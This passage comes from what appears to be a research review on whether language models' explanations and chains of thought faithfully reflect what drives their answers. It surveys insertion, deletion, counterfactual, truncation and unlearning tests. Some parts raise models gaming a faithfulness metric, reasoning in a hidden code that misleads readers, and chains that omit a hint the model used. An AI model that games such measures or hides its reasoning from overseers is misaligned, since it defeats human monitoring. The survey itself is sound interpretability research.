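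An explanation counts as unfaithful in this test if inserting words into the question changes the model's answer but the explanation contains none of those words. The insertions are either randomly chosen adjectives and adverbs or words proposed by a second model trained for the task. The score is the percentage of questions for which the test found an insertion that changed the answer and went unmentioned. Trying more words would uncover more failures, so the score does not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general.

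They applied the rule to free-text explanations, but it works for both word lists and chains of thought. For a word list, the experimenter checks whether the inserted word is on the list. In a chain of thought, the word can appear anywhere in the text. A simple search misses synonyms, and it counts a chain as passing even if the chain mentions the word only to call it irrelevant. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests concepts instead of single words, checking whether the explanations mention the concepts that most affect the answers.

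### How naming more factors games the score

An explanation that repeats the whole question passes the insertion test every time, because it mentions every inserted word, but it doesn't show what mattered. Deletion tests have the same weakness. A list of every word in a review has perfect sufficiency, and redacting all of them should produce the answer "unknown". Madsen and colleagues acknowledged that a model could list every word, but did not see their models do it.

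Siegel and colleagues address the problem by also counting insertions that leave the answer unchanged. A good explanation should mention a word when it changed the answer and omit it when it did not. Their measure, phi-CCT, is the correlation between the two:

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a counts the insertions that changed the answer and appear in the explanation, and c counts those that changed it but do not appear. Among the insertions that did not change the answer, b appear and d do not. A score of 1 means the explanations mention exactly the inserted words that changed the answer, and 0 means that whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to whether it changed the answer.

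Suppose that 10 of 100 insertions change the answer.

| Style of explanation | Mentions among the 10 that changed the answer | Mentions among the 90 that did not | Share of the 10 mentioned | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names nearly everything | 9 | 81 | 90% | 0 |
| Detailed | 8 | 9 | 80% | 0.56 |
| Brief | 5 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Naming nearly every inserted word gives the best result under the original test and zero under phi-CCT. But phi-CCT also ranks the brief style above the detailed one, although the brief style misses half of the words that mattered. This is because most insertions don't change the answer, so unnecessary mentions lower the score a lot. If half of the insertions changed the answer and each style still mentioned words that mattered and words that didn't at the same rates, the detailed style would score 0.70 and the brief one 0.58.

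To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues prompt the same model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plot the share of influential words that the explanations mention against the share of uninfluential ones, and measure the area under the resulting curve. This area, which they call F-AUROC, ranges from 0.5 when mentions carry no information about influence to 1 when they are perfect. If the brief and detailed styles in the table came from one model, that model would score about 0.88.

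They applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions in each of three sets of everyday reasoning questions. Larger models scored higher within each family, and all the measures rose with accuracy. They caution that on everyday questions, a capable model may rely on much the same words as a person would, so an explanation that merely sounds human would name the right words. The trend may not extend to cases where people would disapprove of the model's real reasons, such as a demographic bias. The insertions were single adjectives and adverbs, which cannot reveal reliance on numbers, names or redundant reasons.

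These measures are also unsafe training targets. A model rewarded for a high phi-CCT could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the words the test inserts.

### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer, and then how much each contributed to the explanation. It does not check what the explanation mentions.

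1. Compute every input token's Shapley value for the answer, and divide each by the sum of their absolute sizes. The results lie between −1 and 1.
2. Do the same for each token of the explanation, and average the results.
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two sets of numbers, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites.

Suppose that "boring", "visually" and "ok" contribute 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2 to the answer "negative". If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.78. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so that the explanation draws mainly on "visually" and "ok", CC-SHAP falls to 0.08.

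This method gives each example a graded score, even when edits never change the model's answers. But it requires token probabilities and took about four minutes per example. It also hides parts of the input to compute the Shapley values, so it still has the problem of unusual text. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, tests of this kind do not assess what the explanation says. An explanation that called the film exciting could score well if "boring" had strongly influenced both the answer and the explanation.

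### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model could in principle produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, and someone who saw only the outputs would not know.

The objection is strongest when an explanation passes the test. A failure can be informative even if we know nothing about the model's internals. If adding the word "blue" reliably changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention it, the explanation omitted something that affected the answer. This failure applies only to that explanation; Madsen and colleagues caution that a different prompt might have produced a faithful one.

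The objection also affects chains of thought more than word lists. A word list is a claim about which inputs change the output, and experimenters can test that fairly directly by changing the inputs. A chain of thought also contains claims about what happened between input and output, and the outputs are only indirect evidence of that.

### Why the scores share no common scale

A comprehensiveness of 0.6 means that deleting words lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.6. An area of 0.6 in the truncation test means that cutting the reasoning short often changed the answer. These scores measure different effects, so we can't conclude anything from their being equal. The truncation test can't be applied to a word list written after the answer.

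Even tests of the same kind of explanation can disagree completely. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, almost never changed its answer, however they changed the text. On one set of questions, it scored 100% on the hint and paraphrase tests, which count an unchanged answer as a pass, and 0% on the truncation, filler text and inserted error tests, which count it as a failure. Llama 2 7B's scores on the same questions ranged from 1% to 65%.

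The choice of test can also reverse a conclusion about model size. Larger models did better in Siegel and colleagues' insertion tests, but Lanham and colleagues found that their largest model depended less on its written steps than a smaller one did on most tasks.

The insertion test comes closest to allowing a direct comparison of the two formats, since it can score both on the same questions. But a chain of thought has more room to mention a word in passing than a ten-word list does, so their phi-CCT scores would partly reflect length. The two formats also need different prompts, which may produce different answers. Scores are easier to compare when the test, format and questions are the same. To compare the formats, researchers can measure how well each helps an observer predict the model's answers to new questions.

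## Do models name the words their answers depend on?

When a language model lists the words that mattered most for its answer, the list often includes some that did matter. However, people who have never seen the model can do as well or better by marking the words that seem important to them. Studies so far give little sign that models use special knowledge of their own decisions to write these lists. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024 and from simple classification tasks such as judging film reviews.

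### ChatGPT's word scores in 2023

Huang and colleagues ran one of the first detailed tests in October 2023, on the 100 film-review sentences mentioned earlier. ChatGPT scored every word and punctuation mark from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), either before or after it classified the sentence. The researchers also computed occlusion and LIME scores under the same prompts, then ran the same deletion tests on all three sets of scores.

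| Order | Source of scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Verdict flips when the top word goes | Share of words deleted before the verdict flips | Rank correlation with the effect of deleting each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% | −0.03 |
| Scores first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% | 0.00 |
| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% | −0.02 |
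| Verdict first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% | −0.01 |
| Verdict first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Verdict first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% | 0.02 |

No method was consistently best. ChatGPT's own scores performed about as well as LIME's and came in the same reply as its answer, so Huang and colleagues suggest them as a substitute that needs little computation. But the three methods differed widely in which words they rated as important.

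Some disagreement is harmless, because a review with several damning words can have more than one good short list of important words. Huang and colleagues raise two more worrying possibilities. The tests may be unable to tell good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods may be mediocre and have missed a much better explanation.

### Was the test too weak?

The last column of the table is a check on the test itself. A word's occlusion score is the effect of deleting that word, so occlusion should get a rank correlation close to 1. It got 0.00 and −0.02, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT's scores were right or wrong.

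ChatGPT reported its confidence in round numbers that seldom changed. Deleting a single word left the confidence exactly the same for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT scored the words first, and for 54.5% when it gave the verdict first. Most words therefore tied with a change of zero, and the program broke the ties at random.

ChatGPT gave a score of 0.90 to a film review that read "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". Huang and colleagues then deleted "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" one after another. ChatGPT still gave the remaining text, "One of the, movies", a score of 0.80. The score fell to 0.50 only when they also deleted "One". They think ChatGPT was filling in the missing words or treating the gaps as typing errors. Their prompt had also told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense.

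Their tables include no random ranking of words, so "about level" could mean that all three methods were good or that none was much better than chance. The result also depends on the measure. When they compared only the top fifth or so of the words, ChatGPT's choices had a comprehensiveness of about 0.11, against 0.17 and 0.18 for LIME. But the words ChatGPT listed when asked only for the top few did very slightly better on sufficiency. On this evidence, the "on par" result reflects the tests more than ChatGPT's knowledge of itself.

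Better measurements are possible even for closed models. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that replaces a word with close substitutes and samples many replies to both versions of the prompt. It then checks whether replies differ more between the two versions than among repeated runs of the original. In one example, a model's legal advice depended on a person's name. The method needs no confidence figure from the model, so it avoids the problem of round numbers, but it requires many more queries.

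### Scores that resemble dictionary entries

ChatGPT tended to give round numbers for importance scores, as it did for confidence. The average sentence had 18.2 words but only 2.72 distinct scores when ChatGPT scored the words before answering, and 5.69 when it scored them after. Huang and colleagues suspected that it was imitating how a person would fill in such a list, since people don't think in values like 0.6423.

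The researchers tried to get finer scores by putting worked examples in the prompt. ChatGPT stopped rounding its scores but began copying them from the examples. One example gave the word "great" a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT then gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a review of a different film. It had apparently learned a fixed score for the word, regardless of the word's role in the new review.

The scores can even add up to the opposite of the model's verdict. One review sentence said that it is never a good sign when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT scored the words before classifying the review, giving "good" 0.8, "sign" 0.6, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. Its scores for the whole sentence add up to 2.3, which is clearly positive, yet it classified the review as negative. That verdict was sensible, but ChatGPT can't have reached it by adding up the scores it had just written.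 The mismatch is partly due to the format, since single-word scores handle negation badly.

The prompt may have encouraged this as well. When ChatGPT scored the words first, it had to rate each word's importance on a scale from negative to positive sentiment, not the word's effect on its own decision, so it could have answered from a dictionary of emotional words. The other version of the prompt did refer to each word's importance to "your classification", but it kept the same scale.

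Asking for scores also seems to have made the verdicts less accurate. As described earlier, accuracy fell from 92% to 85% or 88%. It fell to 80% when ChatGPT listed only the top few words before its verdict, and to 83% when it listed them afterwards. The largest gap, 12 sentences in 100, is harder to attribute to chance than the smaller ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment doesn't break down neatly into word scores, so verdicts based on them are less accurate.

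### Results that vary with the model and the task

In their 2024 study, Madsen and colleagues used the redaction check described earlier, without confidence figures. They tested Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Falcon (7B and 40B) and Mistral 7B on four tasks. Llama 2 70B's word lists were faithful when the task was to judge whether one text follows from another, or to answer questions about very simple stories where only a person and a place matter. Its lists did poorly on film reviews and on a harder set of multiple-choice questions.

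Model size alone did not explain the differences. The 7B versions of Llama 2 and Falcon did very badly, but Mistral 7B was far better than any other model at listing the important words in film reviews. The best format for film reviews also varied by model. Mistral did best with word lists, Falcon 40B when it blacked out the words itself, and Llama 2 when it rewrote the review to reverse the verdict. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the explanations alone, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general.

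Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, object that testing only correctly classified texts, as Madsen and colleagues did, can discard more than half of a dataset and hide a basic problem. They kept every text, masked the words that each model listed, and counted how often the answer changed. On two of their three tasks, even masking every word changed fewer than 2% of the answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. These models were heavily biased towards particular labels whatever the text contained, and a list of important words can't be faithful if the answer doesn't depend on the words.

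Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models (trained them further on each task) and repeated the test. The table shows how often the answer changed when the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Input × gradient is an external attribution method that uses the model's gradients.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
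| The model's own list | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Input × gradient | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Words people highlighted | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Every word | 69% | 57% | 81% |

For two of the three models, masking the words they listed changed fewer answers than masking random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text, which would leave less to mask. Fine-tuning may also have made the lists worse. As Llama 3 became more accurate on this task, its lists overlapped less with the words people had highlighted.

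The models looked better on a third task, identifying a doctor's specialty from a short biography, where they were already 83% to 90% accurate without fine-tuning. Masking the words Llama 3 8B listed changed 37% of its answers, compared with 5% for random words and 29% for words chosen by the best attribution method. Mistral's and Llama 2's lists also did better than random words but worse than attribution. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are more faithful, which holds for the fine-tuned models, but the Llama 3 8B result suggests that it is not a general rule.

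### Would a person pick the same words?

In Fayyaz and colleagues' study, people who knew nothing about these models highlighted words to explain the correct answer. After fine-tuning, masking those words changed more answers than masking the words the model itself listed, in all nine combinations of model and task.

Siegel and colleagues cautioned about their own tests that a model may rely on much the same words as a person would. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass their check without any access to its own decision if it imitates people well enough, both when it answers and when it explains.

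They also varied their prompts, asking what "you" would decide in some and what "a human" would decide in others. They thought the "you" wording might do better if the model had some knowledge of itself. For Llama 2 70B, the wording made little difference to how often explanations passed. The lists may still have differed, so this is only weak evidence that the model treats the two questions alike.

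However, models do not always pick the words that people pick. In one example from Fayyaz and colleagues, the first sentence has five children playing soccer and the second has ten children playing. People highlighted "five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten", while Llama 3 8B listed "children" and "playing", leaving out both numbers, as in the peaches list. GPT-4 Turbo's lists were generally the closest to people's. On a fact-checking task, the three smaller models' lists overlapped with people's less than randomly chosen words did.

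Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, compared the words that models listed as important with the words people highlighted and with the models' internals. They tested Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on two tasks. In food recall notices, where one or two words such as "salmonella" usually settle the answer, the models' lists agreed with people's highlights and with a gradient method. In film reviews, where the evidence is more spread out, some lists matched people's highlights exactly and others did not overlap with them at all. The film review lists also showed no correlation with the gradient and attention methods.

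The missing correlation is weak evidence on its own. Gradient and attention methods often give high scores to punctuation, and their graded scores are hard to compare with an all-or-nothing list. The human highlights are stronger evidence. They also did well in the masking tests, which led Randl and colleagues to argue that self-explanations seem faithful because they mimic human judgment. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering models from 1B to 70B parameters, describes a model's list as its "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

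Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, also judged models' word lists by how plausible they are to people and how faithful they are to the model. Masking the listed words had a strong effect in their tests. The models hadn't ranked the words by importance, so the researchers chose the masking order using each word's measured effect on the model. The same lists did less well when the words were masked in random order, so part of the strong result came from the researchers' ranking rather than the models' own lists.

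A model would give better evidence of self-knowledge if it relied on a word no person would choose and listed that word in its explanation. Ordinary film reviews rarely provide such cases. The newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" would be one if the classifier could write its own explanations.

### Editing the text instead of listing words

A model can also identify important words indirectly, by rewriting the text so that its own answer would change. This rewrite is called a counterfactual explanation, and the words the model changes are in effect its list of important words. Experimenters can check the explanation by giving the edited text back to the model in a fresh session and seeing whether the answer changes.

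A model can find the word its answer depends on and still fail to edit the text in a way that changes the answer. In the 2024 study by Randl and colleagues, about 95% of the edits by Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B reversed the verdict on a film review. With food recalls, all three models changed the category in only 11% to 41% of cases. Llama 3 tended to replace "salmonella" with another hazard in the same category, such as "e. coli". The Gemma models often just put the key word in bold.

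A model might list the important words better if it writes an edit first. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, using Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on 100 reviews from each of three collections. They masked the listed words, had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and counted how often the verdict flipped. When the models listed words after comparing the original review with a successful edit, the flip rate was zero to eight percentage points higher than when they were asked for the words directly. For example, it rose from 62% to 69% when only GPT-4o's top word was masked in film-review sentences.

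This measure shows whether replacing the listed words can reverse a review's sentiment, not whether the model relied on those words. The model may fill each gap with a short phrase, so replacing even a word that carries no sentiment can be enough. If someone masks "was" in "The movie was boring", the model can write "was anything but". Tan and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen words, which would have shown how often this happens.

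In September 2026, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested the reverse order with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. In one version of the task, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then edited only those. This version gave the greatest overlap with human highlights in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. Compared with free editing, it raised the share of successful edits in 11 combinations and lowered it in nine. For the three largest Qwen models, it lowered success on both tasks. Listing the words first therefore did not reliably make the edits more successful, although limiting which words may change would make any edit harder.

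Model size had a much larger effect. On film reviews, the average success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Each doubling in size came with a gain of about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their decisions. They tested models from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

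Another possible explanation is that larger models write better. If any competent reader would call a review positive, the model probably will too, whether or not it has any information about how it makes decisions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could test whether a model's own edits reverse its answers more often than edits written by a different model of similar skill.

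Another way to separate general knowledge from self-knowledge is to ask a model for the smallest edit that would change its own prediction. General medical knowledge is enough to turn a patient at high risk of heart disease into an obviously healthy one, but finding the smallest edit requires locating the model's own decision boundary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this on tables of data, where the size of an edit can be measured precisely. The models' edits usually changed the prediction but were far larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for a minimal edit, the edits were often too small to change the prediction.

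A model's edits can be useful even if it doesn't know what its answers depend on, because users can test them. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues sample several edits at a high temperature and keep one that changes the model's answer. In their experiments, this was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

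## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A chain of thought comes before the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it. How much the answer depends on the written steps varies widely between tasks and models. The steps often don't affect the answer to easy questions, but corrupting them often changes the answer to problems that the model can't solve without them.

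### Two routes from question to answer

```
               ┌───> written steps ───┐
  question ────┤                      ├───> answer
               └──── direct route ────┘
```

When the model produces the answer, its context contains both the question and the reasoning steps, so it can use both. To separate their effects, an experimenter keeps the question fixed and changes only the steps. If the answer changes, the steps influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the model could produce it without the original steps, but it may still have used them when they were intact.

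Models may use many of the same internal mechanisms whether they reason first or answer directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identified internal features that several models, including Gemma-2-9B, used in both cases, with similar effects.

### The first measurements, in 2023

The table gives the results of Lanham and colleagues' truncation and inserted-error tests on their 175-billion-parameter model. Higher scores in the first two columns mean the answer changed more often.

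| Task | Truncation | Inserted error | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
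| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks.

A model's answers can depend on the written steps without becoming much more accurate. LogiQA has the second-highest scores for dependence, yet the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Changes from right answers to wrong ones must have nearly cancelled out changes from wrong to right.

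The answer seems to depend more on the written reasoning when the model does worse without it. The scores are highest on the two tasks where the model was right less than half the time without a chain, and lowest on the three where it was right more than 80% of the time. Part of this pattern may come from unstable answers. AQuA has five options, so 28% accuracy is little better than guessing, and almost any edit may change an answer that is nearly a guess.

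Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy over answering without a chain, and rewording the chain barely reduced accuracy. This model therefore seems to have benefited from the content of the steps, not from extra computing time or information hidden in the phrasing.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by counting how often each model's answer changed when it had a full chain of thought instead of none. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other size. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from chains and perhaps could not use them. The team then tested sums of 2 to 16 numbers. Larger models depended less on their written steps, and each model depended less on them for easier sums.

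If model size matters mainly because the same questions are easier for larger models, it should matter less once difficulty is taken into account. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes later work that gives some support to this idea. In that work, a problem's computational demands and a model's reasoning training predicted dependence on the written reasoning better than model size did.

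### Why harder problems should need the steps

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work in each run, which produces one token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues point out in *State over Tokens* (2025) that only the text carries information from one run to the next. (Real systems also store some internal results to save time, but the model could recompute these from the text.) If a problem needs more successive operations than one run can perform, some intermediate results have to pass through the written tokens. Most models can do the single addition in the peaches problem directly, but adding 16 three-digit numbers directly is much harder.

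Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested this on eight open-weight models in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025). Three were ordinary chat models, two were reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and three were distilled models, which were trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The researchers forced each model to answer before it reasoned, then tracked the probability of its final answer after each reasoning step. On average, the final answer differed from the initial one in 25% of cases for the chat models, 24% for the reasoning models and 65% for the distilled models.

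These averages combine tasks with very different results. The table gives accuracy before and after reasoning for one 32-billion-parameter model of each kind.

| Model | Everyday commonsense questions | Law-school admission logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | 87% → 86% | 34% → 36% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 85% → 84% | 32% → 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 19% → 86% | 37% → 80% |

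Qwen3 did no better on everyday questions when it reasoned first, but it could hardly solve the logic puzzles without reasoning. This is what we would expect if models need the written steps only when they can't get the answer directly.

The distilled model needs a different explanation. When forced to answer immediately, it scored 19% on five-option questions, about what guessing would give, although a chat model from the family it was built on scored 87%. The distilled model probably had the knowledge but couldn't produce it without writing out the steps first. If so, it depends heavily on the steps more because of how it was trained than because the questions are hard. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also suspect the training, noting that distilled models learn from written reasoning and get no later training on human preferences.

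*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that answers with and without a chain of thought agreed mainly on questions where the model already had a strong belief. In Jia and Mu's experiment, described earlier, corrupted steps misled Gemma-2-9B about ten times as often on hard reasoning tasks as on grade-school mathematics.

### When does the answer settle?

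A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences, and its answer can settle long before the last one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer from unfinished chains in three ways. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They also interrupted the model partway through and forced it to answer. Finally, they had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and report whether it pointed to an answer yet.

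On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text gave any sign of the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates. The gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Stopping the chain once the probe's confidence was high reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

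Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at chains that had clearly helped, dropping every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Even in these chains, the answer often settled at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest one-sentence jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 26B's answer often settled after only 13–23% of its chain, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the amount of reasoning after the answer has settled depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

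They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for a harder mathematics competition. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the settling point, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. They describe the later steps as having little to no influence, which seems too strong, because changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of answers. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because the runs with altered later numbers kept the original chain intact up to the settling point, while the other runs had no later steps in which the model could recover from the changes.

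There is less evidence about the most capable models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answers to 486 medical questions less than 2% of the time, and calls such reasoning decorative. But removing one step is a weak test if other steps repeat the same information, just as deleting "dull" barely changes a review that also contains "tedious".

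### Measuring which sentences matter

Most of these tests treat the chain as a whole or cut it off at some point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, scored individual sentences. Their approach resembles scoring the words of a question, except that the scores come from experiments and not from the model's own report. They used a distilled 14-billion-parameter model and 20 chains from ten mathematics problems, which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, their main method works as follows:

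1. Keep the chain up to and including the sentence, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Cut the chain just before the sentence, and let the model write a replacement and finish 100 more times.
3. Keep only the runs from step 2 whose replacement differs in meaning from the original sentence.
4. Measure how far the two sets of answers differ.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions:

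importance = Σ p(a | replaced) × ln[p(a | replaced) / p(a | kept)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. If a model answered "19" in 90% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it, and "20" in the rest, the sentence's importance would be 1.03. If the sentence didn't change these percentages, its importance would be 0.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was at first heading for 20, because each of the five digits usually takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first digit's binary form starts with a zero, which doesn't count. In its 13th sentence the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of runs that ended correctly rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point misses this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion and its forced answers were still wrong.

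The two methods therefore give different sentences the most importance. Forced answers make calculations look most important, because the answer changes once the result is written down. Resampling gives more weight to sentences that set a plan or go back on an earlier idea, since many calculations follow almost automatically from the plan.

Resampling has its own weakness, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026). It gives a calculation a score of zero if a capable model would reliably write an equivalent one in its place, even when the answer depends on that calculation. Bogdan and colleagues' step 3 tries to avoid this by excluding equivalent replacements, but that leaves few runs to compare when the model nearly always writes one.

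Du and colleagues measured how much each step changed the probability of reaching the same final answer, using 50 runs per step. For Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps shifted that probability by more than 0.1. Chains for the hardest competition problems almost always had at least one such step, while chains for easier problems often had none.

Readers can't easily pick out the important steps. In one chain the model twice wondered, in much the same words, whether it had made an error. The first time, the probability of its final answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in a coordinate and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues had language models judge which steps were important from the text. The judges did better than chance but fell far short of the best score that the noisy measurements allowed. *Reasoning Models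 Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a step's importance can be detected from the model's activations but not accurately from the written chain.

### Erasing what a step says from the model

Editing a chain leaves the same information in the model's parameters, so the model may reconstruct what is missing. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the parameters instead. They train the model until it is less likely to write one step of a chain, then ask it the question again without a chain. If the answer changes, they conclude that the step expressed information the model had been using.

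This tests the direct route. The researchers used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain. Erasing a step changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of these questions, depending on the model and task, even though omitting the whole chain had changed none of them. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task, erasing a step changed the answer more often than inserting an error into the text did. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, the figures were 40% and 16%. So a chain can describe information that the model relies on even when the answer doesn't depend on writing it down.

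Tutek and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, because erasure can fail and a model may have several valid ways to reach an answer. However, side effects of erasure could inflate the figures. Erasing a step left about 95–99% of answers to other questions unchanged. If each erasure had a 3% chance of changing an unrelated answer, five independent attempts would change it at least once 14% of the time. Erasing steps that state the answer itself also reveals little about the reasoning. The study tested four small chat models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks that relied on facts, which the researchers expected to be easier to erase than arithmetic.

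*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses a related method, scoring each reasoning step by how much a targeted change to the model's parameters shifts the model's confidence in the answer.

### Why influence is not enough

Even if changing a step reliably changes the answer, the step could still mislead a reader. Levy and colleagues compare a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. Each time, the person can read the board and add one word. They need the notes to solve the problem, but the notes may leave out calculations done in their head or be written in a private code.

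Their mathematical example uses the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first comes from multiplying the first earlier number by the last, the second by the second to last, and so on, then adding the products. For the sixth number, this gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. A program could instead write every number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtract the 10 whenever it reads a number, and report 42 at the end. The result would depend on every written number, but none would have the value a reader would assume.

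The example shows that influential text can mislead, but not that models' reasoning usually works this way. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered accurately, but those models were specially trained. Lanham and colleagues tested reworded reasoning and found no sign of a code in the phrasing, but a paraphrase would keep the numbers, so the test couldn't reveal a code like the one in the example.

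Edits with a predicted result are more informative. If someone changes 24 to 25 in the coded sequence, the program reports 44. A reader who applied the usual rule to the written numbers would expect 1,024, and the mismatch would show that the numbers don't mean what they seem to. In the peaches problem, if changing the last step to 17 + 11 = 29 makes the model answer 29, the model is probably reading that number as a person would. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designs each intervention so that it should produce a known answer, rather than counting any change as success.

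If someone inserts an error into a model's reasoning and the model still gives the right answer, the test counts this as unfaithful. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that the model's user may want it to ignore the error.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a chain of thought can influence a model's answer without accurately reporting what led to it, and can be accurate without influencing the answer. They put hints in prompts and examined cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In two of the distilled models, chains with no acknowledgement of the hint often still raised the probability of the hinted answer step by step. In the reasoning models, that probability was usually high before the first step and stayed high, even when the chain included an explicit statement that the model had used the hint.

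## Does the written reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

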